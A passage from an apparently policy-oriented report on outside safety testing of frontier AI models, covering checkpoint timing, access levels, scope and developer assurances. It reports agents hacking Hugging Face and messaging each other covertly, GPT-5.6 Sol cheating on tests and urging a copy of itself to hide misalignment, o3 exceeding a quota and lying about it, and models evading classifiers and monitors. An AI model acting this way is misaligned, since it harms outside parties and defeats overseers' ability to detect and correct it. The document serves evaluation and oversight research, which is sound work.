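On 19 December, two weeks after publication, OpenAI added a list of the model versions tested to the card. OpenAI had tested refusals and similar behaviour on the released model, but its tests for severe risks and the outside experts' attempts to find dangerous behaviour used a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI had since improved the model's ability to follow instructions and required formats, but judged that the earlier results still applied.

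That judgement looks weakest for hacking. The near-final o1 solved 13% of OpenAI's university-level hacking exercises, while the older o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the difference largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, and it improved o1's instruction following before release. The released model may therefore have been better at hacking than the published score suggests. A higher score might not have changed OpenAI's rating of low cybersecurity risk, but repeating the exercises on the released model would have measured its hacking ability more directly.

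OpenAI launched an improved version of o1 on 17 December, a day before the institutes published their summary. The system card does not cover this version.

OpenAI repeated more of its tests for o3-mini, a smaller model it released in January 2025. That model also improved slightly between a near-final checkpoint and launch. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, the company carried over its conclusions from expert probing and from two studies of persuasion with human participants, and ran everything else on the final model. This division is sensible because repeating an automated test takes much less time than bringing people back for another study.

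### Carrying findings over to the released model

An outside evaluator with little time can use the same approach on a smaller scale. It needs to plan the comparison before the final checkpoint arrives:

1. Record which version produced each result. The record should include the developer's identifier for the checkpoint, the date of the run, and the system prompt, tools and safeguards in use.
2. Get a written list from the developer of what changed between that version and the release, including any bugs it fixed.
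3. Choose a fixed subset of the tests and run it on both versions, with the same scaffold and budget.
4. Decide in advance how large a difference will trigger a full re-test.

The evaluator can use the list of changes to choose tasks for the subset. If the developer has improved tool use, the subset should include tasks that the earlier version failed because it used tools badly. Tasks that the earlier version solved about half the time are also useful because an improvement or a decline will show up in the score, while tasks that every version solves give almost no information about what changed.

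Some changes should trigger new tests, whatever the results of the re-run subset. If the released product can search the web and the early version could not, re-running tests without web access will miss the difference. The list of changes also comes from the developer and has to be taken on trust, but the re-run gives some protection if the list is incomplete.

The evaluator can set the trigger for a full re-test at twice the standard error of the difference between the two versions' success rates, so that chance alone would seldom cause a re-test. The standard error measures how much the success rates of equally capable versions typically differ by chance. If the subset has 40 tasks and the evaluator runs each task five times on each version, there are 200 attempts per version. The standard error is then at most √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200), or 5 percentage points, where 0.25 is the greatest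 variance that a pass-or-fail result can have. A difference of 10 points would therefore lead to a full re-test.

A smaller subset saves time but makes improvements harder to detect. With a single attempt at each task, the standard error could be as high as 11 points. The trigger would then have to be about 22 points, so a fairly large improvement could be missed. An evaluator whose early results were close to a danger threshold should run more attempts or plan to test the final version in full.

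Agreeing on the trigger beforehand commits the developer to a definite rule and makes it harder for anyone to explain away an inconvenient result just before a launch. The agreement should specify what happens if the re-run exceeds the trigger and too few days remain before the release, such as whether the developer will delay the release or the evaluator will publish its findings as applying only to the earlier version.

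If the final checkpoint arrives too late to run even a subset of the tests, the evaluator can run that subset on the public model after launch. The result can no longer affect the decision to release, but it can correct the published record. Publishing may also be easier then. METR could freely publish the parts of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation that relied only on access since made public.

### Why the final checkpoint may come too late

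A test of the exact model that a developer releases still comes after months of training and internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, compares testing before release with crash tests for cars, which suit products that mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model can endanger others while still inside the company. Outsiders could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals of its own, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

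METR also points out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from its public service, which stops customers from misusing it there. But someone could still steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as long as the company keeps them. Apollo Research expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them.

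Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier in development.

The incident involved agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task by themselves. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled either in many of the training environments. In July, OpenAI gave one of the models a set of very hard hacking exercises. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions elsewhere and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private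 data.

An OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages and the internet access in late May. The security alert that led OpenAI to uncover the agents' activity came on 19 July, after the break-in. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to early signs.

Apollo's point is hard to dispute for the model that caused most of the damage, because OpenAI never planned to release it and so there was no release candidate for an outsider to test. The point is less certain for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part but had already been released. Agents running on that model reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. A suitable test before release might have revealed a tendency toward such behavior, although METR's evaluation of the model focused more on capability than on alignment.

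Giving outsiders an earlier checkpoint might not have been enough either. The agents exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's own infrastructure and built on each other's messages, and an evaluator running separate tasks on its own systems could easily have missed both. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on the controls around a model as much as on the model itself. OpenAI had tools for monitoring its models' chains of thought but did not run them on these exercises. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. An evaluator with access only to the model could not have known that the monitoring was off.

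Early checkpoints may still reveal problems that are harder to find in the final one. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers a model that secretly pursues harmful goals. Testers could miss this in the final checkpoint if the model avoids acting on those goals when it could be caught, and if they can't understand its reasoning well enough to work out what it would do otherwise. The tendency might be easier to see in an intermediate checkpoint, before further training obscures it. Apollo is very uncertain about how often this would happen, but thinks even a plausible chance justifies checking.

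Testing during training would also avoid some of the time pressure described above, because evaluators could work without holding up a release. Apollo Research proposes embedded evaluation as the remedy. It has a stake in the idea, since its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month trial inside OpenAI.

### Why developers still need tests before release

Testing the final checkpoint is still useful because it can help a developer decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to add. METR itself considers testing before release probably necessary, though not sufficient. Release gives many more people access to a model, including people who want to use it for cybercrime or to learn how to make weapons. Testing beforehand is especially important when the developer plans to publish the weights, because the developer can't take them back afterwards.

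A developer can also delay a model's release because of problems it found elsewhere. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI was delaying its Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices. By then, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Such testing can therefore reveal dangerous behaviour, but in these cases it also caused some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

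A test of a finished model can provide some evidence about models still in development. METR used its results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to estimate how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally for 60 days before the release. Its worst-case estimate was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR rounded this up to 20 hours and considered even that too short for a model to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying.

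But this method depends on past trends continuing, and METR warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could disrupt them. It also projects later models' capabilities and gives little indication of how they will behave. METR did not assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's alignment. The problem in the Hugging Face incident was partly the agents' ability to hack, but they also cheated, kept going on tasks they could not solve and followed instructions from other agents. A projection of the length of task they could complete would not have predicted those actions.

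## Choosing the access and tools evaluators receive

A score measures how often a model succeeded under the conditions of one test. Evaluators need more than the ability to send the model prompts if they want to know why it behaved as it did or what it could do without its safeguards.

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models and information that it intends for the public or considers ready for its products. When an evaluation needs deeper access, such as a helpful-only model or non-public information, OpenAI offers it under strict security requirements. OpenAI judges whether the need is justified, so evaluators who ask for deeper access have to explain what they couldn't find out without it.

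### What each kind of access is for

Most of the access in the table below is in addition to an ordinary API connection. Zero data retention, in the last row, means the developer does not keep the evaluator's prompts or the model's outputs.

| Access | Question it helps answer | What goes wrong without it | Risk or cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | How does the model respond to these inputs? | Nobody outside can test the model before release | Staff time, and possible leaks about an unreleased model |
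| Tools and token budgets | What can the model do when it can act and keep working? | Scores understate its ability on long tasks | Computing costs, and real harm if the model misuses a tool |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | Does the model lack an ability, or does a filter block it? | A blocked answer looks like inability | Testers learn where the safeguards are weak |
| Helpful-only model | How much dangerous help could the model give if it never refused? | Refusals hide what the model knows | A thief or dishonest tester could use it to cause harm |
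| Raw chain of thought | Is the model cheating, sandbagging or reacting to the test? | A good result may have a bad explanation that nobody sees | Rivals could learn how the model reasons |
| Fine-tuning | Could a little more training bring out a hidden ability? | Evaluators mistake a dormant ability for an absent one | Computing costs, and leaks of methods for removing safeguards |
| Model internals | What information does the model use, whatever it writes? | Evaluators have to guess from its outputs | Someone could steal or reconstruct the model |
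| Internal documents and test results | How did the developer train the model, and what problems does it know about? | Evaluators repeat old work and rely on assurances | Trade secrets could reach competitors |
| Zero data retention | How does the model do on tests that the developer has never seen? | Evaluators hold back their best tests or risk the model later training on them | The developer can't search old records for misuse |

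Developers' own tools are not always the best ones for a test. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, it estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold. The two sets of tasks were not identical, but the gap is large. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work. If METR had only been able to use the Codex scaffold, it would have reported that the model was much less capable.

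Limits on how long a model can work can also affect its results. In hacking tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), Pattern Labs gave GPT-5 up to 50 turns per challenge. The model solved 17 of the 18 easy challenges, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. With more turns, GPT-5 might have solved some of the hard challenges, since a larger token budget greatly improved performance on UK AISI's own hacking tasks.

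The same system card allows a rough comparison of testing with and without inside knowledge of the safeguards. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5 through the API. It found one possible way past every layer of protection against biological misuse, but this badly degraded the model's answers. UK AISI had prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's policy on biological content, the design of the monitoring system and the monitors' own chains of thought. It found several ways to overcome the model's refusals without making the answers worse, and one of them also got past all the other layers. UK AISI was part of a longer collaboration and had different staff, so better access may explain only part of its success. But OpenAI said it shared the material so that the institute could find weaknesses more easily than a malicious user could.

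Testing a helpful-only model is a good way to measure ability, but the results are poor evidence of how the public model behaves. In Apollo Research's tests, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 acted deceptively in 28% of runs, compared with about 4% for the ordinary version. Developers also use helpful-only models in their own tests. Anthropic used a helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 5.5 to measure how well it could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, because Anthropic would have learned nothing about the model's skill from a refusal.

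Zero data retention can conflict with other kinds of access. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI offered METR visible reasoning only on a connection without zero data retention. This may be why METR read the reasoning in only 81 transcripts, though METR doesn't say so. Evaluators have reason to keep private tasks off a connection that stores them. Developers can limit the risk of misuse without keeping records. For example, OpenAI screens outputs for dangerous biological content even for customers whose data it doesn't retain.

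### Why questions and answers may not be enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for deeper access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access gives full access to the system, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and its gradients, which show how a small change in one part would affect the result. Grey-box access lies in between. The paper also introduces "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

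Their main argument is that a black-box test can produce an example of a failure but can't rule failures out, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Evaluators have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss failures that only an odd input triggers. A developer who knows the tests could also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

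Casper and colleagues illustrate the alternative with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an evaluator worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the evaluator can compare the model's answers across many examples and hope the examples are representative. With white-box access, the evaluator can train a small program to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics, which is stronger evidence that it won't tailor its answers to them.

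White-box access also makes attacks more efficient. An attacker who has the model's gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a forbidden answer, and often ends up with a string of gibberish that no human would think of trying. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones.

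Developers train models to withhold dangerous knowledge, and fine-tuning access lets evaluators test how easily that training can be undone. Several studies have found that further training on a few harmful examples can undo it almost entirely. The risk is greatest when customers can fine-tune the model or when someone might steal it. OpenAI tested this risk by fine-tuning gpt-oss, and outsiders reviewed that experiment but did not run their own.

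*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* has limits as evidence. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from better access. Most of the methods it recommends had worked on open models or small ones, and the authors acknowledge that the tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The argument that white-box access would reveal more is convincing, but nobody had measured how much more an evaluator would find in a leading commercial model.

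*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box testing. It calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and points out that the same test works on any model, with less risk to the developer than stronger access. It also argues that the results reflect how a system would behave in practice. This last advantage has weakened since models began to recognise tests, because they may answer an evaluator differently from an ordinary user. The two papers mostly agree on the rest, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being enough.

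### Security and trade secrets

Developers object that deeper access could expose their models and methods. Stolen weights would give a competitor the results of years of work and could give a criminal a model without safeguards. Even modest access can reveal how a model is built. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which people worked out details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next token.

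If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a particular harmful one-word answer, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Evaluators want log-probabilities because they show the model's chance of giving that answer directly, which saves time and tokens.

Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection. A developer could run the evaluator's white-box tests on its own servers and send back only the results, so the weights never leave those servers. It could also host evaluators on its premises, much as nuclear facilities host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Contracts could include confidentiality duties and rules against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

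Remote testing can still expose a model's weights, because an evaluator could reconstruct them from some results, such as the products of weights and activations. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else settles the dispute. They don't say who that should be, and a developer that can refuse all access has little reason to accept an outside ruling.

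Evaluators who work with several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Developers already face this risk because they regularly hire each other's researchers, who know far more. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to control how evaluators use deeper access, but a weaker reason to refuse it.

### Three proposed levels of access

To make agreements easier to compare, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. Each includes everything in the level before it.

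| | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | API, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, ability to switch filters off | System prompt, tools, broad topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, filter responses | Settings used in the product, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
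| AL3 | Activations, gradients, more flexible fine-tuning, full access to filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, thresholds for filters | More than 20 business days | Exceptional jumps, or release decisions that depend on the results |

The paper matches these levels to three phrases in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This interpretation is the paper's own, and the paper predicts it will change. It argues that AL2 is already within reach for leading developers, because this level is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably reduce those that remain.

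AL1 is meant to be the lowest acceptable level, but few published evaluations reach it. METR had much of the model access that AL1 requires for GPT-5.6 Sol, including the raw chain of thought, but OpenAI and METR did not publish how many days METR had. Evaluators had 10 business days for Claude Opus 5.5, half of what AL1 requires. A developer could therefore provide unusually open access to a model and still fall short of AL1 because of its launch schedule.

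A developer also can't make up for withholding one thing evaluators need by giving them more of another. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave may be very hard to find through the API, even if the evaluator has read all the training data. A shortage of time reduces the value of everything else the developer provides, since an evaluator with a week can't make much use of thousands of pages of internal reports.

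Labels such as "grey-box" need checking too. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues include fine-tuning in white-box access. An agreement that lists each item, as the table does, avoids this confusion.

### What reading GPT-5's reasoning added

The GPT-5 evaluations in summer 2025 show what raw chain of thought can add to evidence from a model's actions. Apollo Research ran 26 tests of deceptive behaviour on the model, with more than 4,600 samples in total. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, half the rate of the older o3, so it looked like a clear improvement when judged by actions alone.

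Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, though OpenAI limited how fast Apollo could read it. The transcripts showed deceptive reasoning before the covert actions, so the actions were unlikely to be accidents. GPT-5 also often thought about what a typical test looks like or what the grader wanted, but it did so less often in the runs where it went on to deceive. This correlation suggests that GPT-5 behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested, although it sometimes deceived even after considering that possibility. Apollo concluded that it had become harder to tell whether the model was trying to be honest or to pass the test.

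METR used GPT-5's reasoning to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. An AI monitor searched 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it. METR's staff then read some of the reasoning. In one run, the model correctly named the METR task it was working on, while in others it guessed the wrong test or the wrong organisation. METR thought that a sufficiently capable model could have deliberately undermined the evaluation, but that GPT-5 was very unlikely to have done so without leaving signs.

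METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that this review of the reasoning also caught many cases of cheating. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called the evaluation more meaningful than those of earlier models. She credited both the better access and improvements in the science of evaluation.

A monitor can still miss sandbagging. A later one, based on GPT-5, caught 79% of the artificial examples METR tested it on. A model's written reasoning may also differ from whatever determines its answer. METR studied this by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always showed that it had used it. The result suggests that monitoring works best against complicated schemes, which a model can't easily carry out without writing anything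 down. Simple underperformance, such as giving a wrong answer to an easy question, may need no visible reasoning.

### Developer assurances in place of access

Reading the chain of thought is useful only if the developer hasn't trained the model to hide its intentions there. METR couldn't check this for GPT-5 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it asked OpenAI. METR published a summary of the answers for each model, and the table below is based on the summary for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The assurances and the assumptions they support come from METR, but the consequences in the last column are inferred from how METR used each assumption.

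| OpenAI's assurance | What it supports | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant abilities | The test scores reflect what the model can do | The scores are too low, and further training could restore the ability |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and there is no particular reason to think its reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume | Transcripts without signs of sandbagging are reassuring | The 81 transcripts say little about the model's intentions |
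| The abilities that METR measured fit the growth in computing power used for training | The model is not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | Experience with older models is a poor guide to this one |
| OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts METR's main results | People with fuller access would reach similar conclusions | OpenAI may know that the evaluation is wrong |
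| OpenAI has shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically | METR's elicitation was adequate | OpenAI's staff can get much more from the model than METR could |
| OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it handle critical security work without some human oversight | The model had few easy chances to sabotage evidence or security | The evidence that METR relied on may itself be compromised |
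| Confidential information supports METR's assumptions about future models | A 20-hour time horizon is a safe upper limit for the next six months | More capable models could arrive sooner than METR expected |

Small differences in the wording of a developer's answers matter. For GPT-5, OpenAI said that no known technique or internal tool would drastically improve performance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said that it had shared any such technique with METR. The later statement could be true even if a powerful technique existed, as long as METR had it too. An evaluator who keeps the developer's exact answers for each model can spot such changes and ask about them.

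OpenAI can also give an assurance honestly and be wrong. Several of the assurances cover only what OpenAI knows or has reason to expect. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI did not know everything its agents were doing, so an honest answer about the agents would have been incomplete. Because every answer comes from the same company, an evaluator can't use one to verify another.

Still, assurances have some value. A company that puts a specific answer in writing has to find out whether it is true, and would be embarrassed if it were exposed as false. METR reported that OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. Giving assurances is also much less of a burden on the developer than opening its training records, and for a model far below any danger threshold, assurances may be enough. For a model close to a threshold, the evaluator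 needs a way to test the most important assurances. Fine-tuning could show whether the developer had suppressed an ability, and training records could show whether it had rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning.

Internal documents can provide some of that evidence. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had a draft of an internal review of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions. The risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability, and METR tried to mark where such evidence informed its own conclusions. Anthropic has since begun giving METR employee-like access. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power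 and training, is commercially sensitive.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. That would let investigators examine the cause directly instead of accepting the developer's explanation.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: good access, no reliable estimate

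By June 2026, METR had much of what evaluators usually ask for. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought and the "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI had also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

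METR still could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used for grading. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

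METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The spread is so wide partly because of how METR estimates the time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which success falls to 50%. A simple version is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

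Suppose β is 1 and the longest tasks take 20 hours. If the model succeeds on 40% of them, its time horizon is about 13 hours. If counting cheating as success raises that rate to 90%, the time horizon rises to 180 hours, far longer than any task the model was tested on. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how a few disputed attempts on the longest tasks can greatly change the estimate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which cheated much less and failed more of the long tasks, how cheating was counted changed the estimate by only about an hour.

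Each way of treating the cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be untrue. Counting it as success credits the model with an ability it may not have. Excluding the attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves gaps in the data on long tasks.

Better access could not solve this problem. Raw chain of thought can help an evaluator recognise cheating, but it can't show what the model would have achieved if it had tried to solve the task properly. A version without safeguards wouldn't help either, because it removes refusals, and refusals weren't the cause. METR thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks may also affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators may be able to reduce cheating by changing that wording.

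METR therefore fell back on the long-term trend and OpenAI's benchmark scores, and judged from them that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model would make fully automated AI R&D possible or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. These judgments may well be right, but the evaluation relied on OpenAI's own test results even though METR had unusually good access to the model.

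The same difficulty arises with other models and when evaluators have more than API access. In its October 2026 assessment at Anthropic, METR had extensive internal information, yet much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. A month later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Their evidence came from public models, so restrictions on access before release can't fully explain the difficulty.

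For alignment, more access could still make a large difference. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour as partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and disclosed it to METR. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, OpenAI would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But monitoring that catches a clumsy model might still miss one that hides its misbehaviour more carefully. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

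METR recognised this weakness and said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether a model misbehaves less or just hides it better requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which METR says traditional testing before release cannot provide.

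## Drawing the boundary of what is tested

METR scoped its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol to focus more on what the model could do than on what it was inclined to do. Descriptions of scope often name only a domain, such as biology or hacking, but two evaluators in the same domain can test quite different things.

### What a scope has to specify

Even a single domain covers several skills. Pattern Labs divided its hacking tests of o3 into avoiding detection, attacking a simulated network, and finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI reports that o3 averaged a 51% success rate on avoiding detection and 29% on each of the other two. An evaluator who tested only avoiding detection and called it "cyber" would have overstated o3's hacking ability.

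Evaluators also have to decide whether they are testing the model's ability, its inclination or the safeguards around it. In one set of tests, Apollo Research told o3 in the system prompt to sabotage another AI model, and found that it could. Because o3 was following an instruction, the tests did not measure whether it would choose to sabotage anything. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied inclination in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by putting models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI company and checking whether they sabotaged safety research.

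Some tests fall in between. Apollo gave o3 an urgent training job, too few computing credits to finish it, and an instruction not to change the quota. The model raised the quota from 100 credits to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the limit. Nobody asked o3 to lie, but Apollo gives the model a goal in these tests and strongly nudges it to pursue it, so it is hard to say how often o3 would do this in ordinary use.

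Safeguards need their own tests. Anthropic, for example, offers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. Testing Mythos 5.1 shows more of what the model can do, but evaluators have to test Fable 5.1 to learn what the public can get it to do.

Another choice is whether to test only the model or also the company around it. A model that is able and willing to sabotage research does less damage if its developer notices quickly. METR therefore separates alignment from control, meaning whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. An evaluator can't assess control by testing the model alone.

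The scope should also state whether the evaluation covers public release or use inside the company. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR looked mainly at the risks of further development, because the dangers it studied could arise before a model is public. Outside testers rarely see internal use directly. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or launched other agents with permission checks disabled. At that rate, an outsider who checked 500 completions would have less than a 5% chance of seeing one such case.

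### Who tested o3

For o3, OpenAI gave five organisations early access and let individual red-teamers (people who try to provoke harmful behaviour) test how the model handles images. The table below follows OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. The last column shows whether OpenAI included the testers' findings in its account of their work.

| Area | Outside testers | What they tested | Findings included |
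|---|---|---|---|
| Working autonomously | METR, UK AISI | Ability | METR's only |
| Deception and scheming | Apollo Research | Inclination, and ability to sabotage | Yes |
| Hacking | Pattern Labs, US AISI, UK AISI | Ability | Pattern Labs' only |
| Biology | US AISI, UK AISI | Ability | No |
| Chemistry | UK AISI | Ability | No |
| Safeguards | UK AISI | An early version | No |
| Images | Individual red-teamers | Which model's answer was least safe | Yes |
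| Refusals, jailbreaks, invented facts, bias, identifying people in photos, conflicting instructions, image generation | **No outside body** | | |
| OpenAI's internal use of o3 and its controls on that use | **No outside body** | | |

Three organisations tested hacking, so readers could have compared three sets of results if OpenAI had included them all. OpenAI concluded that o3 did not reach its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, one of the three categories it tracked most closely. Two governments tested o3's knowledge of biology, but OpenAI did not report whether their results supported that conclusion.

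The safeguard testing covered less than it appears to, because UK AISI had only an early version. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI used an academic benchmark and prompts written by human red-teamers, but it ran the tests itself.

The outside testing went further than OpenAI's framework required. Apollo tested for deception, which was not one of the framework's three tracked categories, and found that both models sometimes misled users and developers. Only Apollo covered this area, so no one else outside OpenAI could check its findings.

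### Who tested Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and ran most of the evaluations itself. The next table is based on the models' system card. "None listed" means the card has no heading for outside work in that area, although Anthropic may mention a smaller contribution in the text.

| Area | Outside testing | What Anthropic tested itself |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D | METR | Internal research tasks, signs of faster progress |
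| Safeguards against hacking | Outside testers | Robustness and coverage |
| Prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) | Outside red-teamers | Coding, computer use and browsing |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Red-teamers with and without expertise; organisations not named in the conclusions | Automated tests |
| Hacking ability | **None listed** | Four sets of tests |
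| Alignment and honesty | **None listed**, apart from one incident that a partner reported | Simulated scenarios, training data, model internals |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias, elections | **None listed** | Standard test sets |
| Internal use | **None listed** | Monitoring of staff use |

Outsiders tested whether people could get past the hacking safeguards, but the card lists no outside test of the hacking ability that makes those safeguards necessary. Anthropic had reported such a test for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, with results from UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Jones reported that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI.

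Alignment seems the most important gap. Anthropic had recently raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during hacking tests had made the company less certain. It also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An outside assessment would have been especially useful here because Anthropic's risk estimate had just changed and depends so much on its own monitoring.

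METR's part was much better documented. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on three tasks over 10 business days, with the model's reasoning visible. It also had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

That answers only part of Anthropic's question. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. To assess the second condition, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling of the pace that it could attribute to AI, and relied on internal measures, many of which it redacted from its public risk report. METR considered it out of scope to assess how Anthropic calculates such figures, but suspected that one of them was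 too high. Anthropic's technical staff had estimated that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive.

Other developers' coverage is uneven too. OpenAI lists three outside evaluations of hacking in the contents of its GPT-5.5 system card, by Irregular and the US and UK institutes, and one of sandbagging, by Apollo. Under AI self-improvement, it lists four tests but no outside evaluation. METR tested o3 for autonomy, so someone who read only about that model could wrongly assume that an outsider always covers this area.

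### Where exclusions come from

A developer can exclude an area by not inviting anyone to test it. It can also narrow the kind of work it asks for, as OpenAI did when it had outsiders review its gpt-oss experiments instead of running their own. OpenAI chose this limit itself, though it had practical reasons.

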